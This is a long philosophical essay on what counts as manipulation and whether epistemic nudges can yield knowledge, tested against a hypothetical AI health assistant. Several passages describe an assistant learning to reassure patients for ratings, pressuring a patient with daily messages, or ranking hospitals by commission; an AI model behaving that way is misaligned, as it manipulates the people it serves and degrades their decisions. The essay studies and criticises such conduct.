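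Defining manipulation as influence that bypasses reason also covers a good deal of innocent behaviour. A job applicant may dress up, though one smart outfit is little evidence of what he is usually like. Graphic pictures of diseased lungs may give smokers no new information, and an appeal to the Golden Rule asks people to imagine how an action would feel to the person it affects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions whether any of these is manipulative in itself. Klenk adds testimony, since we often accept what a credible person tells us without consciously weighing the evidence. If that counted as bypassing reason, nearly every answer that people accept from a reliable assistant would be suspect.

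We could call all of this manipulation and say that only some manipulation is wrong, but then we would need to know what makes it wrong. Or we could broaden the idea of reason to include some emotions, so that fear of a real danger counts as a rational response. But then we would have to decide which emotional appeals are legitimate, which is close to the question that the idea of bypassing reason was supposed to answer. Neil Levy's claim that nudges themselves give people reasons would broaden the idea of reason in a different way.

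The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as the main difficulty for the approach. If we take "bypassing" literally, we miss most real manipulation. If we take it loosely, we have to call job applicants manipulative, and if we count emotions as reasons, the original problem remains. The encyclopedia does not rule out a better definition, and it says there is something compelling in the idea that manipulation is hostile to reason.

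### Influence that makes deliberation worse

Perhaps manipulation makes a person's reasoning worse without bypassing it. Jason Hanna suggested in 2015 that at least some manipulation is the intentional use of non-rational means that worsen a person's deliberation. By this definition, the pictures of diseased lungs would not be manipulative if they help a smoker take seriously a risk she already knows about. The job applicant might still be manipulative, since an interviewer who is swayed by a suit presumably makes a slightly worse choice.

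We still need to know what counts as worse deliberation. One possibility Gorin considers is that the manipulator puts the person in a state of mind that stops her from reasoning properly. In his example, officials who want more power get a compliant press to frighten the public, then introduce a bill they present as a security measure. Frightened people give safety too much weight, so the bill passes with little opposition.

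But a manipulator can also exploit a weakness that is already there. Gorin describes a ninety-year-old patient who wants every treatment that might extend her life. Her doctor thinks a certain treatment would be futile and doesn't intend to provide it. To avoid an argument, he tells her that 10 per cent of patients don't survive it, when he could equally have said that 90 per cent do. She decides that it is too risky. The doctor has used the framing effect to lead her to a decision that makes little sense given what she cares about, without frightening or confusing her in any unusual way. For Gorin, this suggests that subverting someone's reasoning means preventing it from serving its function of helping them achieve their own ends.

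Gorin then gives a case where framing does the opposite. A severely depressed patient finds it hard to make the decision that her own considered judgment supports, so her doctor frames the options in a way that leads her to make it. Gorin thinks this is manipulation but not wrong. Anyone who reserves "manipulation" for influence that is open to moral objection can reply that the doctor isn't manipulating her.

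Massimo Renzo (2025) offers the most developed version of this approach. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he holds that manipulators intentionally interfere with a person's efforts to respond to her reasons, so that she either fails to do what she has reason to do or does it for the wrong reason. Renzo denies that manipulation bypasses reasoning, because the manipulator needs his victim to deliberate and arranges things so that her deliberation serves his ends.

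This lets Renzo explain why manipulation can be wrong even when it helps. In the earlier example, a friend uses a manipulative tactic to keep a woman from returning to an abusive partner. The friend wants her to achieve her own goal, but on Renzo's view he still imposes the end of achieving it on her and doesn't treat her as free to decide whether and how to pursue it. That would explain why it seems better to help her in some other way.

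Renzo's phrase "for the wrong reason" is close to the belief-outcome criterion, which also depends on what a belief is based on. An assistant whose soothing voice convinces a patient to have an operation that really is better for her can fail both tests. But Renzo's test also covers reasons for action, and it requires that someone interfere intentionally.

### Whose reasons count?

The case of the ninety-year-old patient shows why it matters which reasons we mean. The doctor led her astray by the standard of her own values. But suppose that declining the treatment was the right choice, because it could do little for her and somebody else needed it more. If the job of reasoning is to lead people to whatever they objectively have most reason to do, the doctor's framing led her to the right answer and the doctor subverted nothing. Renzo could still object that she declined for the wrong reason,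 but the simpler accounts have to choose between judging her decision by her own values and judging it by what she objectively had most reason to do.

Using the person's own reasons as the standard also has problems. In another of Gorin's cases, Jacques believes that without God, life would be meaningless and he would have no reason to go on living. His cousin James, who stands to inherit his money, presents him with the most powerful arguments against God's existence. Jacques thinks them over, accepts them and kills himself. He reasoned correctly from what he believed and valued, yet it seems clear that James manipulated him. An objective standard can explain this, because James exploited a mistaken belief about what makes life worth living.

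But an objective standard requires somebody to decide what people really have reason to do, and Tarsney's objection to building such judgments into AI systems also applies here. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists other kinds of reason, such as moral, prudential and procedural ones, and says that these accounts are hard to evaluate until their defenders choose among these kinds.

For a health assistant, a reasonable compromise would be to count the reasons a patient would have if she knew the medical facts and kept her own values. The doctor who framed the treatment as a 10 per cent risk would then have subverted his patient's reasoning, whatever he thought about the best use of the hospital's money. The compromise would not help with Jacques, whose mistake was about values. It would also leave the assistant unable to object when a patient's values seem harmful to her, which some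 people will consider a serious gap.

### Manipulating people with good reasons

Gorin argues that even the objective standard fails, because a manipulator can leave a person's reasoning entirely intact. He imagines a presidential candidate named Green who cares only about global warming. She knows she can't win on that issue, so she asks polling experts what voters want, adopts the most popular policies on everything else, and argues for them persuasively. She wins, then aggressively pursues environmental policies that most of her voters oppose. If the popular policies were also the right ones, voters who chose her for them acted on good reasons, but she still seems to have manipulated them.

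His explanation is that manipulators care whether a reason works, not whether it is good. Good reasons often work best, so manipulators often use them. In later work (2018), he suggests that manipulation is influence that deliberately fails to track reasons, and that this need not involve bypassing or subverting anyone's rationality. Green's arguments fail to track reasons because she would have argued just as well for the opposite policies if the polls had favoured them.

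One might answer that Green's offence was hiding her priorities, and that the arguments themselves were fine. So I doubt this case completely refutes the agency-bypassing account.

The belief-outcome criterion may even handle this case better. If the polls could easily have gone the other way, believing what Green argues could easily have led voters to false beliefs. In that case, their beliefs about her policies are unsafe even though they are true.

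Klenk's indifference criterion generalises the point about motives by holding that manipulators don't care whether their methods reveal reasons. He first called this carelessness, but changed the name because manipulators often plan with great care. A fraudster who poses as a child in distress to get money from a parent need not want the parent to believe something false. He would use an honest method if it worked as well. Jongepier and Klenk argue that indifference also separates manipulation from coercion, because a robber does care whether his victim sees that she has a good reason to hand over her wallet.

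On Klenk's view, manipulation depends on how someone chose the influence, rather than on how the patient reasons. Suppose two assistants give a patient the same clear explanation of her operation. One assistant's developers chose the explanation because it helps patients understand their options, while the other's chose it because it increased bookings in a trial. Klenk's view implies that only the second assistant manipulates her, even though she reasons equally well with either. That seems odd as a description of what happened to her, but it makes more sense as a way to decide which assistant to trust with the next patient, for whom the explanation that leads to the most bookings may not be the clearest.

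The job applicant is a problem here too, since he presumably chose his suit for its effect. Jongepier and Klenk leave open whether negligent influence between people who have no duty of care towards each other is a benign kind of manipulation or not manipulation at all. This matters less for the surgery case, because a health assistant's developer plainly has such a duty.

### What does the account need from an AI system?

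Hanna and Renzo both include intention in their definitions. Jongepier and Klenk distinguish two possible requirements. The general one is that a manipulator must be able to act intentionally at all, and the specific one is that the manipulator must have a particular intention, such as making someone believe a falsehood. If the general requirement holds and AI systems have no intentions, an AI system can be a manipulator's tool but not a manipulator itself.

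The specific requirement looks too strong even for people. Marcia Baron thinks it is enough that manipulators aim to get someone to do what they want and are reckless about the means, and that they may be unaware of this aim. Kate Manne describes a woman who gives extravagant gifts to relatives who neglect her. The gifts serve to make them feel guilty, though she doesn't consciously intend this. If she is manipulating them, manipulation doesn't require a conscious plan, and people and AI systems differ somewhat less than they first appear to.

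Carroll and colleagues set out to describe manipulation that an AI system's designers did not intend. They examine four features that a definition might include: incentives, intent, covertness and harm.

A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so increases its reward in training. Researchers can represent this with a causal influence diagram, which shows how a system's decisions affect the world and its reward. The system has an incentive to control something if a path runs from its decisions through that thing to its reward. For example, suppose developers train a health assistant on patients' ratings:

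message → how reassured the patient feels → rating

The assistant then has an incentive to reassure patients, whether or not they should be reassured. An incentive isn't sufficient for manipulation, because the assistant may never learn to act on it. It isn't strictly necessary either, because an untrained system could manipulate someone by chance. Incentives are still worth studying because developers can change them, and because Carroll and colleagues expect them to cause much of the manipulation that systems learn.

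They say a system has intent if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. They make no claim about whether it has a mind. One definition they discuss, by Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner, is roughly that a system intends an action if it performed the action, could have done something else, and expected no alternative to serve its goals better. Checking the last condition requires knowing the system's goals and its picture of the world, which are not readily accessible in a language model.

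A behavioural test of intent may be easier. Suppose patients stop responding to reassurance, and the assistant switches to alarming messages that keep bookings at the same level. If it adapts like this whenever its influence weakens, it appears to be planning to get bookings. A definition that left out intent altogether would be too broad, because it would include things a system did only once while trying out actions at random.

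Covertness is hard to measure. Researchers can ask people whether they noticed an influence, but people may be wrong about how a system works, and the question itself may prompt them to say yes. Testing how well people can predict the system's behaviour would give indirect evidence, but this would take a lot of work for a large language model, which even its designers don't fully understand.

To measure harm, we have to compare what happened with what would have happened otherwise. If we compare a person with how she was beforehand, a news service that informs her seems to harm her by changing her beliefs. We could instead compare her with how she would have been without the system, but the result depends on whether we assume she would have used a competitor's product or nothing at all. Carroll and colleagues do not settle on a definition, but they conclude that we can't rule out that AI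 systems learn to manipulate people without anyone intending it, and that precautions are probably warranted.

*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) defines an output as manipulative if it is likely to shape people's beliefs, preferences or behaviour, does so by exploiting cognitive biases and heuristics or misrepresenting information, and is likely to subvert or degrade their decision-making. The definition doesn't mention intent or covertness, and a developer could in principle apply it without knowing anything about the system's goals.

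They also distinguish harm caused by the process of persuasion from harm caused by its outcome. If someone uses sound arguments to persuade a parent to give a child a nutritious meal, not knowing that the child is allergic to an ingredient, the outcome is harmful but the process is not. They focus on harmful processes partly because they think people agree more about which processes are harmful than about which outcomes are. Gorin's cases suggest less agreement than this about what makes a process manipulative, though probably enough to rule out gaslighting and threats.

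They identify the mechanisms by which AI systems persuade and the model features that contribute to each. They group the mechanisms under six headings: trust and rapport, human-like traits, personalisation, deception, manipulative strategies such as fearmongering, and changes to how choices are presented. Flattery, for instance, helps build rapport. Their proposed remedies include testing models for these behaviours and using other models to classify outputs as manipulative.

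Looking for specific features is more practical than asking whether a conversation subverted someone's reason, but most of the features have innocent uses. El-Sayed and colleagues see little inherent harm in personalisation, since it is reasonable to mention someone's past burnout when advising them to take a break. Trust makes people more receptive to good arguments as well as to manipulation. A developer who finds one of these features therefore knows where to look, but she still has to judge whether it degraded anyone's decision-making. To do that, she has to decide what counts as making deliberation worse.

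Some recent philosophy makes intent less central to manipulation, though it does not remove the problem of intent. In a 2025 book that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, Cohen argues that manipulation has no strict definition, and that influences are more manipulative the more they resemble operating a person like a mechanism. Relevant features include an intention to influence someone in this way, exploitation of psychological vulnerabilities, a lack of transparency and unwanted effects on the person, but no particular set of features is required. On this view, an AI system without intentions could still come fairly close to a clear case of manipulation. The drawback is that developers have no clear threshold to stay below.

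Lawmakers have also tried to avoid relying on intent. The 2023 wording of the European Union's proposed ban on manipulative AI, quoted by El-Sayed and colleagues, covers certain techniques that have either the objective or the effect of materially distorting people's behaviour. The techniques must also cause, or be likely to cause, significant harm, so applying the ban would involve the difficulties of measuring harm.

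### Pressure

Pressure can change what someone does without changing her beliefs about what is best. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes an example by Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King in which a doctor makes clear that he will be upset if his patient refuses a drug. The patient isn't convinced that taking it is best, but is intimidated and agrees for the sake of their relationship.

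Similarly, suppose a health assistant messages a patient every morning to say how disappointed it is that she hasn't booked her operation. She still thinks the operation is wrong for her, but eventually she books it to make the messages stop. Her only new belief is that booking will stop them. This belief is true, she has good evidence for it, and it could not easily have been false. The belief-outcome criterion therefore doesn't count this as manipulation, even though the assistant has treated her badly.

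The agency-bypassing account may not do better. Jongepier and Klenk note that pressure often gives people a good reason to yield. If the patient decides that a quiet morning is worth having an operation she didn't want, she may be responding sensibly to a reason the assistant created. That seems unlikely for surgery, but it is quite likely for a small purchase or a newsletter.

Or she might still think that refusing is best, even taking the messages into account, and give in anyway. Philosophers call this akrasia, or weakness of will. Robert Noggle argued in 2025 that manipulative pressure works by getting people to act against their better judgment. If he is right, the pressure interferes with the last of Gorin's four abilities, acting on one's judgment, and the agency-bypassing account can explain what is wrong with it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it remains to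 be seen whether Noggle's explanation will prove convincing. It does not seem to fit people who calmly decide that resisting isn't worth the trouble. Klenk's view covers them more easily, since an assistant that sends the messages only because they work is indifferent to the patient's reasons whether or not she acts against her judgment.

If a developer surveyed patients about the merits of the operation before and after they used this assistant, she would find no change in their views. To detect the pressure, she would have to ask them what they thought was best and compare their answers with what they booked.

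## Can a nudge give someone knowledge?

A nudge can change what a patient believes without giving her a reason to believe it. This differs from pressure, which can get her to book an operation without changing her beliefs. If the belief a nudge produces can still be safe, and even amount to knowledge, then requiring safety alone does not rule out influence that bypasses reasoning.

Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein popularised the word "nudge" in a 2008 book about helping people make better decisions. They used it to mean a change in how options are presented that predictably alters behaviour without forbidding any option or significantly changing economic incentives. Putting fruit at eye level in a cafeteria is a nudge, but taking cake off the menu isn't, because it removes an option.

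### Nudging beliefs

In *The Possibility of Epistemic Nudging*, Grundmann applies the idea of nudging to beliefs. A doxastic nudge intentionally makes someone more likely to believe something, disbelieve it or suspend judgment. It works by triggering shallow mental processes, which are neither fully deliberative nor reflective. Unlike brainwashing, it doesn't change the facts presented or remove the person's ability to revise her belief when she gets new evidence. Doxastic nudges can include mentioning a claim first, treating it as common ground, or naming a high number before asking for an estimate.

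Some nudges, such as calorie labels, supply information for people to think about. Brute nudges supply none and work only through automatic processes. Grundmann's argument is about brute nudges because they seem least able to produce knowledge.

Piedrahita and Vermaire, in *Nudging for Judging that p*, object to the condition that the facts stay the same. On a strict reading, hardly anything is a doxastic nudge. Someone who sees a well-liked actor in a politician's advertisement has learned a new fact, that the actor appears in it, and the advertisement works because she notices this. On a loose reading, the definition covers ordinary evidence. If you hold up your new phone, your friend will quickly believe, without deliberating, that you have one, but you haven't nudged her in any interesting sense. Piedrahita and Vermaire propose that a nudge is an influence whose effect does not come from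 giving the person reasons, even if it happens to give her some. This seems an improvement, but we must then decide what counts as a reason before we can tell whether something is a nudge.

### The party-loyalty case

Grundmann's main example is about John, the charismatic leader of a political party, who commits a murder. He doesn't confess, but the evidence puts his guilt beyond reasonable doubt, and the court convicts him. His party refuses to accept the verdict. The members have the evidence, but loyalty, John's charisma and confirmation bias keep them from responding to it.

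Alicia, the court's public relations manager, decides to counter these biases with another one. She tells the story of the trial in a way that makes John seem suspicious and unpleasant, and she picks official pictures in which he looks unsympathetic, even ugly. As a result, most of the members, including Mia, come to believe that he is guilty. Does Mia know that John committed the murder?

Mia's belief is true, and Alicia acted on knowledge of John's guilt. But Mia relied on her feelings about John, not on the evidence of his guilt. She in effect replaced the hard question of whether he was guilty with the easier one of whether she liked him, a mental shortcut psychologists call the affect heuristic.

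Grundmann nevertheless argues that she can know it. His argument has these steps:

1. Knowledge is safe belief. The believer needs no further evidence or skill.
2. The method behind Mia's belief includes Alicia. It is something like forming beliefs under Alicia's guidance.
3. Such a method is safe if the nudger knows the facts, wants people to have true beliefs about them, and nudges systematically and effectively.
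4. Alicia meets these conditions.
5. Mia has no undefeated evidence against her belief, or against the way she formed it.
6. Therefore, Mia knows that John committed the murder.

The first step assumes that safety is enough for knowledge, which is disputed. The second relies on distinguishing methods by factors outside the person's mind. If Mia's method were simply to respond to the way people frame a story, it would be unsafe, because liars also frame stories.

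The conditions in the third step ensure that the nudger would not easily have led people to false beliefs. A nudger who tossed a coin to decide whether to promote the truth or a falsehood could not give anyone knowledge, even when the toss led her to promote the truth. Grundmann says that the nudger must "typically" have knowledge herself, because of cases like Jennifer Lackey's creationist teacher, who reliably teaches a theory of evolution that she doesn't believe. This qualification helps when the nudger is an AI system, because we need not decide whether a health assistant knows anything or wishes anybody well, as long as it has a robust tendency to steer patients towards true beliefs.

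Grundmann adds the fifth step in a note, to answer the objection that misleading evidence can destroy knowledge. This step is quite restrictive. Suppose a patient's own surgeon has told her that an operation is wrong for her, and a health assistant nudges her into believing it is right. Even if the assistant is correct and highly reliable, she doesn't gain knowledge unless she has an adequate answer to what the surgeon said. Mia is in a better position because the evidence from the trial outweighs whatever she might cite in John's favour.

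Brute nudging can produce knowledge if knowledge is just safe belief and the method of forming the belief includes the nudger. Grundmann makes a similar claim about justified belief, for which he thinks a reliable method may be enough.

### Are nudges a kind of testimony?

Neil Levy thinks Grundmann misdescribes nudging. In Levy's view, nudges typically work by giving people reasons, so they don't bypass reasoning. Someone who makes an option stand out is implicitly recommending it, and a recommendation from a trustworthy person is evidence that the option is good. It is still evidence even though people may respond to it automatically and without noticing it.

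Levy's view rests on a broad idea of reasoning, which he sets out in an essay for The Philosophers' Magazine. He says a reasoning mechanism takes in information and responds to it according to how strong a reason it provides. Fast, unconscious processes can do this. Someone who jumps away from a long thin object on the path, without checking whether it is a snake or a stick, has responded sensibly to the risk. Fast processes go wrong when they receive the wrong kind of input, but so does careful reflection. People tend to accept an invalid argument when they already believe its conclusion, such as "All elephants have big ears, Dumbo has big ears, so Dumbo is an elephant." We don't conclude from this that arguing with people is disrespectful, and Levy thinks we should be equally slow to condemn nudging.

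Levy has also suggested nudges meant to help people respond to evidence. According to BMJ's *Nudges in a post truth world* (2017), people tend to dismiss what political opponents say, even on empirical questions such as climate change, and are more receptive when the source shares their ideology. One nudge could therefore be to choose a messenger the audience will listen to. Levy's best example is probably a partisan news channel that corrects a false story its own side wants to believe. The channel is unlikely to do this without strong evidence, so viewers have a good reason to trust the correction.

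Grundmann objects that Levy over-intellectualises some nudges. People often stick with a default option because changing it takes effort, even though the default may carry an implicit recommendation. Grundmann also objects that many brute nudges involve no suitable reason at all. For example, people copy their peers, avoid an option more when it is described as a loss than as a missed gain, and vote for the candidate they like most when they can't tell who is best.

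Levy replied that each of these could be a rational response to evidence. Agreement among one's peers is often a sign that they are right, and a speaker's choice of words can reveal what she recommends. He said that a feeling about someone could be a kind of testimony from oneself. He also thought his view had the advantage of explaining so many nudges in the same way.

Grundmann replied to his critics in a second paper, *The Possibility of Epistemic Nudging*. He accepts that Levy can explain most nudges this way, but says Levy must also show that the explanation describes what actually happens in people's minds. An explanation isn't more likely to be true just because it covers more cases, as conspiracy theories show. Loss framing also affects people who are only considering a hypothetical case, when nobody is recommending anything. Mia's dislike of John may be a cue, but it doesn't support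 the conclusion that he killed someone. If she is supposed to be relying on her own belief that he is guilty, she must already have that belief, and it can't be a reason for itself.

Grundmann argues more generally that a response to reasons should change when the reasons do. In Solomon Asch's 1951 experiment, people had to say which of three lines matched a reference line. When the experimenter's confederates gave an obviously wrong answer, participants agreed with them 37% of the time, even though they could see the lines themselves. Grundmann also cites an experiment in which more people paid for their coffee when a large picture of watching eyes hung behind the machine. He thinks social pressure explains both results better than evidence does.

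Neither experiment is ideal for his purpose. Someone can go along with a group without believing what it says, and paying for coffee isn't a belief. But his general point suggests a test. Suppose a health assistant keeps mentioning pain relief, and a patient comes to favour the operation. If Levy is right, she has taken the repetition as a recommendation, so it should stop influencing her once she learns that a random process chose which benefit to repeat. If it still influences her just as much, she probably wasn't responding to an implicit recommendation. Grundmann calls his verdict tentative and says that the question needs much more empirical research.

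### Could Mia's belief rest on the evidence after all?

Jonathan Matheson and Valerie Joly Chock agree with Grundmann that nudging can lead to knowledge, but disagree with his explanation. In *The Possibility of Epistemic Nudging*, they argue that a person's belief can rest on her evidence even when a nudge triggers it.

One way to argue that Mia's belief is based on the evidence from the trial is to adopt a doxastic account of basing, on which she only has to think that the evidence supports her belief. A causal account is more promising. It requires a strong enough causal connection between the reasons and the belief, but the reasons need not be the only cause. They rarely are, and if every other cause spoiled the basis of a belief, we would have few justified beliefs. Perhaps Mia would have accepted the evidence from the start if loyalty had not stopped her. In that case, Alicia's pictures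 removed the obstacle, and the evidence then caused her belief.

Grundmann calls this possibility nudging to reason. He finds it interesting and says he had not considered it, but he doubts that nudges usually work this way. The affect heuristic works from feelings and doesn't use evidence at any later stage. In his story, Alicia's pictures would have convinced Mia even if she had known nothing about the evidence from the trial. That evidence matters only because it prompted Alicia to act and because it leaves Mia with no good evidence on the other side. He argues that evidence is part of a belief's basis only if it plays a strong enough causal role. When a nudge produces a belief, evidence typically doesn't play such a role, so nudged beliefs typically don't rest on evidence.

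Grundmann invented Mia's case, so he can decide whether the nudge would have worked without the evidence. With a real patient, we would have to find that out, and the answer may well differ between two people who saw the same message.

Matheson and Joly Chock also criticise Grundmann's own account. They raise the problem of choosing the method, and Grundmann offers no solution to it. They also object that his account allows people to know things without any evidence. They compare this to Laurence BonJour's example of Norman, who has a reliable power of clairvoyance but doesn't know it. One day Norman finds himself believing, correctly, that the president is in New York. Most people feel that he isn't justified, since from his point of view the belief came from nowhere. Grundmann replies that people already know some things without evidence, such as what they themselves are thinking. In his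 view, Norman's problem is that the belief looks to him like a hunch, which gives him a reason to distrust it.

That reply creates a problem for nudging. If Mia realised that an ugly photograph had changed her mind, she would surely have a reason to distrust her belief too, unless she also learned how reliable Alicia is. So knowledge from a brute nudge may last only until the person looks closely at where it came from. If a health assistant relied on such nudges and then honestly explained them, its users might lose the knowledge they had gained.

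In their last criticism, Matheson and Joly Chock question whether Alicia's plan would work. They cite evidence that shocking pictures from the COVID-19 pandemic did little to change doubters' minds and tended to reinforce what they already believed. If Alicia's pictures persuade Mia but hardly anyone else, then Alicia's nudging isn't effective, and Grundmann seems committed to saying that Mia doesn't know. It seems unfair that Mia's knowledge should depend on how stubborn other people are.

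Grundmann replies that other people's errors can matter. If you happen to read a stopped clock only when it is right, the false beliefs of those who read it at other times help to show why you don't know the time. He adds that one could also define the method separately for each person. A simpler reply is that safety, as he defines it, is about the false beliefs a method produces. Party members who ignore the pictures keep a false belief they already had, which Alicia didn't produce, so their stubbornness shouldn't make Mia's belief unsafe. That would change if the pictures backfired and gave wavering members a new belief in John's innocence. Similarly, an AI assistant that often fails to persuade patients may still give knowledge to those it does persuade, but one that gives some patients new false beliefs may not.

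### Nudges and good reasoning

One could also grant that nudged beliefs are often irrational and ask only whether nudging leaves people worse off. A nudge would then be justifiable as a way to improve someone's beliefs if it makes her more likely to form a true belief without making her more likely to form an irrational one.

The second condition is easier to meet than it sounds, because people are often subject to the same bias whether or not anyone nudges them. A health assistant has to mention some consideration first, and whatever comes first may have extra influence. If it opens with pain relief because that leads more patients to true beliefs, those beliefs are not necessarily less rational than if it had chosen the order carelessly. But suppose someone overestimates how many accidents vaccines have caused, and the assistant mentions a random low number to bring her estimate down. Her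 estimate may become more accurate, but the assistant has added an irrational influence, since it didn't need to mention a number at all.

These conditions are about whether nudging improves on the alternative, so meeting them doesn't show that the person has knowledge. A nudge that raised the chance of a true belief from 30 to 40 per cent could meet them, although the method would be far from safe. Meeting them also doesn't show that the nudge is morally acceptable, since someone might object to it even if it improved her beliefs.

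Parmer (2023), in *Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence*, questions the assumption that people reason badly when someone nudges them. He breaks nudging into three parts. The nudge is a feature of a situation that lets someone use a heuristic, a simple rule for deciding from a few considerations. She is nudged when her disposition to use that rule is triggered. A nudged action follows if the disposition then leads her to decide and act.

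Suppose an assistant takes a patient through a list of hospitals one at a time, and she books the first that meets her needs. She has used the satisficing heuristic, the rule of taking the first option that is good enough. Parmer thinks that reasoning well means using good rules and being ready to set them aside when there is reason to. Satisficing is often a good rule, since comparing every hospital takes time and may gain her little. She can also drop it if she suspects that a better hospital is further down the list, or that the assistant ordered the list for someone else's benefit.

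Parmer concludes that a responsible nudge should lead people to use a rule that is good in their situation. The process should draw on their own view of what they have reason to do, and seeing a reason to do otherwise should be able to interrupt it. He says that whether seeing such a reason actually stops a nudge from working is an empirical question that nobody seems to have studied directly. If it doesn't, the worry that nudges undermine people's guidance of their own actions would become much stronger.

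Even a nudge that meets all three requirements can be manipulative. Parmer imagines a grocer who puts the snacks with the highest profit margins by the entrance and better snacks at the same price near the tills. Customers sensibly take the first snack that is good enough, and the grocer profits from this. Parmer thinks this leaves customers' ability to guide their own actions intact but undermines their autonomy in some other way.

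An assistant could do the same by listing first whichever adequate hospital pays it the largest commission. This is a problem for both tests. The patient's belief that the hospital is good enough is true, could not easily have been false, and rests on what she has read about it. She has also reasoned competently. If this is manipulation, as it seems to be, it is wrong because of the purpose the assistant's design serves, which neither test covers.

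### Is basing just the agency account in disguise?

If safety were the only requirement, Alicia's influence on Mia would pass the belief-outcome criterion. It fails because the criterion also requires good reasons, at least if the photographs alone convinced Mia. The belief-outcome criterion may therefore rule out brute nudges only by relying on the agency-bypassing account. A belief acquired without reasoning will usually not rest on reasons, so the two tests may rule out brute nudges on the same grounds.

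Safety and basing are separate conditions. Fratantonio's *Can Epistemic Paternalistic Practice Make Us Better Epistemic Agents?* describes Jenny, who believes whatever she reads in a book, including fantasy novels. Her parents leave her with history books and a single fantasy novel. She happens to pick up a history book and reads that the Second World War ended in 1945. Her belief rests on good evidence, but many epistemologists would say it isn't safe, because she could easily have picked up the fantasy novel. If Grundmann is right, Mia's case is the reverse, because her belief is safe but doesn't rest on her evidence.

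We can continue Mia's story to test whether basing reduces to the agency-bypassing account. A month after the pictures changed her mind, she reads the court's judgment, follows the evidence, and sees that it is overwhelming. She then learns how Alicia chose the photographs. She is annoyed but still believes that John is guilty, and she would stop believing it if someone showed that the evidence was forged. Her belief now rests on good reasons, even though it began with a bias.

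Mia's belief as it is now is acceptable under the belief-outcome criterion. What Alicia did is still objectionable under the agency-bypassing account, because she changed Mia's mind by bypassing Mia's reasoning, and nothing Mia read afterwards changes that. The two tests therefore differ even when the belief-outcome criterion includes basing, since basing is about what supports a belief at a given time and bypassing is about how someone influenced it.

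The two definitions can also differ the other way round. Suppose an assistant gives a patient a clear and balanced explanation, and she ignores it and believes what she hopes is true. Her belief fails the criterion because it doesn't rest on good reasons, but the assistant hasn't bypassed her reasoning.

This answer depends on how we decide what a belief is based on. If a belief always rests on whatever first produced it, Mia's belief will always rest on the photographs, and basing moves much closer to the agency-bypassing account. That seems too strict, since people often find good reasons for things they first believed for bad ones. It is more plausible that a belief rests on whatever sustains it now.

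The case is harder if the photographs influenced how Mia read the judgment. If they only removed the loyalty that had kept her from taking the evidence seriously, her belief can be based on that evidence, as Matheson and Joly Chock suggest. But if she now dislikes John so much that a flimsy case would have convinced her just as easily, the strength of the evidence has very little to do with why she believes he is guilty, even though she has good reasons and can recite them.

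For decisions that can't be undone, the criterion should apply to the belief a person holds when she decides. Suppose a patient agrees to an operation on Monday because of a nudge, has it on Tuesday and reads the evidence on Friday. She may end up with a well-based belief, but that does little to validate the consent she gave on Monday.

### An assistant that stresses pain relief

In the salience version of the surgery case, the health assistant gives the patient full information but keeps stressing an end to her pain. Suppose the assistant is reliable about this operation, its developers want patients to reach true beliefs, and it uses this emphasis only when the operation is better for the patient. She comes to believe that the operation is better for her. If the assistant is part of her method of forming that belief, and she has no undefeated evidence against it, Grundmann's argument implies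 that she knows the operation is better for her.

Her case differs from Mia's because pain relief is a real reason to have an operation, whereas an ugly photograph has no bearing on whether John killed someone. On Parmer's account, making a consideration salient typically isn't a nudge, because the person uses the consideration in her reasoning. Grundmann does count making a claim salient as a doxastic nudge, but that better describes an assistant that keeps repeating "the operation is better for you" than one that keeps mentioning a benefit.

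So the patient may well have based her belief on a good reason, but it is less clear that she gave that reason the right weight. If fear of the operation had kept her from thinking about her pain at all, the repetition may have helped her weigh it properly, and it could pass both tests. If she had already taken the pain into account, the repetition may have led her to give it more weight than it deserves by her own values, and to forget that 10 in 100 patients die. Her belief might still be true and safe, but it would rest on a distorted view of the reasons. The assistant would also have made her deliberation worse, so on this reading the repetition would fail both tests.

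A developer could test whether an assistant's emphasis influences people more than the reason it stresses by asking volunteers about two hypothetical operations. The assistant describes both with the same emphasis, but one ends the pain in 80 of 100 patients and the other in only 20. If the volunteers favour the second nearly as often as the first, the emphasis is influencing them more than the reason is. If they favour it much less often, they are responding to the strength of the reason, even though the assistant chose which reason to stress.

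A well-meaning assistant that nudges people may also leave them more open to manipulation by malign ones. Grundmann admits that a benevolent nudger misses a chance to make people more resistant to malign nudgers and to their own biases. He thinks it may be better to correct a bad habit of thought than to counteract it with another, though nudging might still be attractive where education fails.

Daniella Meehan, whose view Fratantonio discusses, is more pessimistic. She compares nudging to wrapping a vase in bubble wrap. The vase is less likely to break while wrapped, but it is just as fragile. She also thinks that people who rely on nudges will become lazy thinkers from lack of practice.

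Fratantonio replies that whether the effects of nudges last is an empirical question, and that the evidence so far is mixed. She also finds a tension in Meehan's view, since if nudges can't improve people's habits, it isn't clear why they should worsen them. The muscle comparison may answer this, because disuse can weaken an ability even if nothing trains a new one. But Fratantonio is right that some nudges give people information and get them to think, so the worry applies mainly to brute nudges.

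The worry is especially serious for Grundmann's account because he includes the nudger in the method. A patient who trusts whatever her reliable assistant stresses, and later trusts whatever a commercial chatbot stresses, may be thinking in exactly the same way both times. Only her first belief is safe, and nothing she has learned from the first assistant helps her notice the difference. Neither test would detect this from the first conversation alone. A developer could show a misleading but emphatic message from another source to long-term users and to people who have never used the assistant, and see whether the long-term users are easier to fool.

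## Is it manipulation to frame or select accurate information?

A health assistant can tell a patient that 90 in 100 people survive an operation or that 10 in 100 die, and both sentences state the same fact. It can also choose which facts to mention, for example by describing the pain relief and leaving out the long recovery. These practices cause different problems, because a patient who hears only the survival rate can work out the death rate, but she can't work out how long the recovery takes from the fact about pain relief.

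### The same figures as lives or deaths

*On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies* (McNeil and colleagues, 1982) reports the best-known experiment on framing medical risks. The researchers asked 238 patients with various chronic conditions, 491 graduate students and 424 doctors to imagine having lung cancer and to choose between surgery and radiation therapy. Some people read their chances of living, and others read their chances of dying. In all three groups, those who read their chances of living found surgery substantially more attractive.

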